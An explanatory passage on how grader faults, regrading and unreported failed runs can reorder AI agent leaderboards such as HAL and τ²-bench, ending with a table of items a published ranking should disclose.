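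Sometimes the grader never scores a run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested nine models on airline customer service in two harnesses, one general-purpose and one built for the benchmark. The general-purpose harness scored 13 percentage points lower. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader, which runs only when a conversation formally ends. The general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation, so the grader scored only 51% of its runs and HAL recorded the rest as failures.

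When Liu graded the saved runs under the benchmark's own rule, the success rate of the general-purpose harness rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap between the two harnesses. Regrading also changed the order of 48 of the 351 possible pairs among 27 sets of runs from the two harnesses. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, so part of it may be credit for doing nothing. On tasks that required a change to the database, the rate rose from 28% to 33%.

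The worst-case check would have revealed this error. With almost half the runs ungraded, the success rate could have been from 30% to nearly 80%, a range that includes the other harness's score.

Corrections can reorder a leaderboard too. An announced repair to τ²-bench's grader reversed the order of four of 136 pairs and moved gemini-3-flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the regrading program misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. HAL's maintainers confirmed the faults Liu had reported and added warnings within five weeks, but left the old numbers in place.

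Readers can seldom find such errors themselves. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed, broken or skipped runs next to the headline score. It also regraded saved outputs under different reporting rules. Scores changed by up to 20.9 percentage points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places on τ-bench.

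### What a published ranking should disclose

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model, harness and settings of each agent | On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, o4-mini's success rate ranged from 42% to 99% across four run modes. |
| Task list and version, with any tasks left out | Dropping or repairing tasks changes the success rate even if the agents stay the same. |
| Time, token and money limits, and whether agents knew them | Each of A, B and C comes first under some time limit. |
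| Number of runs with each kind of ending, for each agent | A timeout, a wrong submission and a crash can all appear as the same zero. |
| Share of runs graded, and the grader's version | HAL's 13-point gap came from runs that nobody had graded. |
| Rule for reruns, and the number of runs replaced | Extra attempts raise a score if they depend on the result. |
| Scoring formula, penalties and treatment of cheating, with the date the scorer fixed them | A scorer who chooses the rule afterwards can choose the winner. |
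| Time and cost per run, with the method of counting | HAL counted some model calls twice, which doubled the cost of 70 of the 134 runs Liu checked. |
| Interval for the difference between each pair, with ties marked | Neighbouring ranks often differ by less than the luck of the task sample. |
| Settings at which each pair changes order | Readers can see whether the order holds for their own deadline and fallback. |
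| Result and time of every run, by task | Readers can apply a different rule without paying for new runs. |
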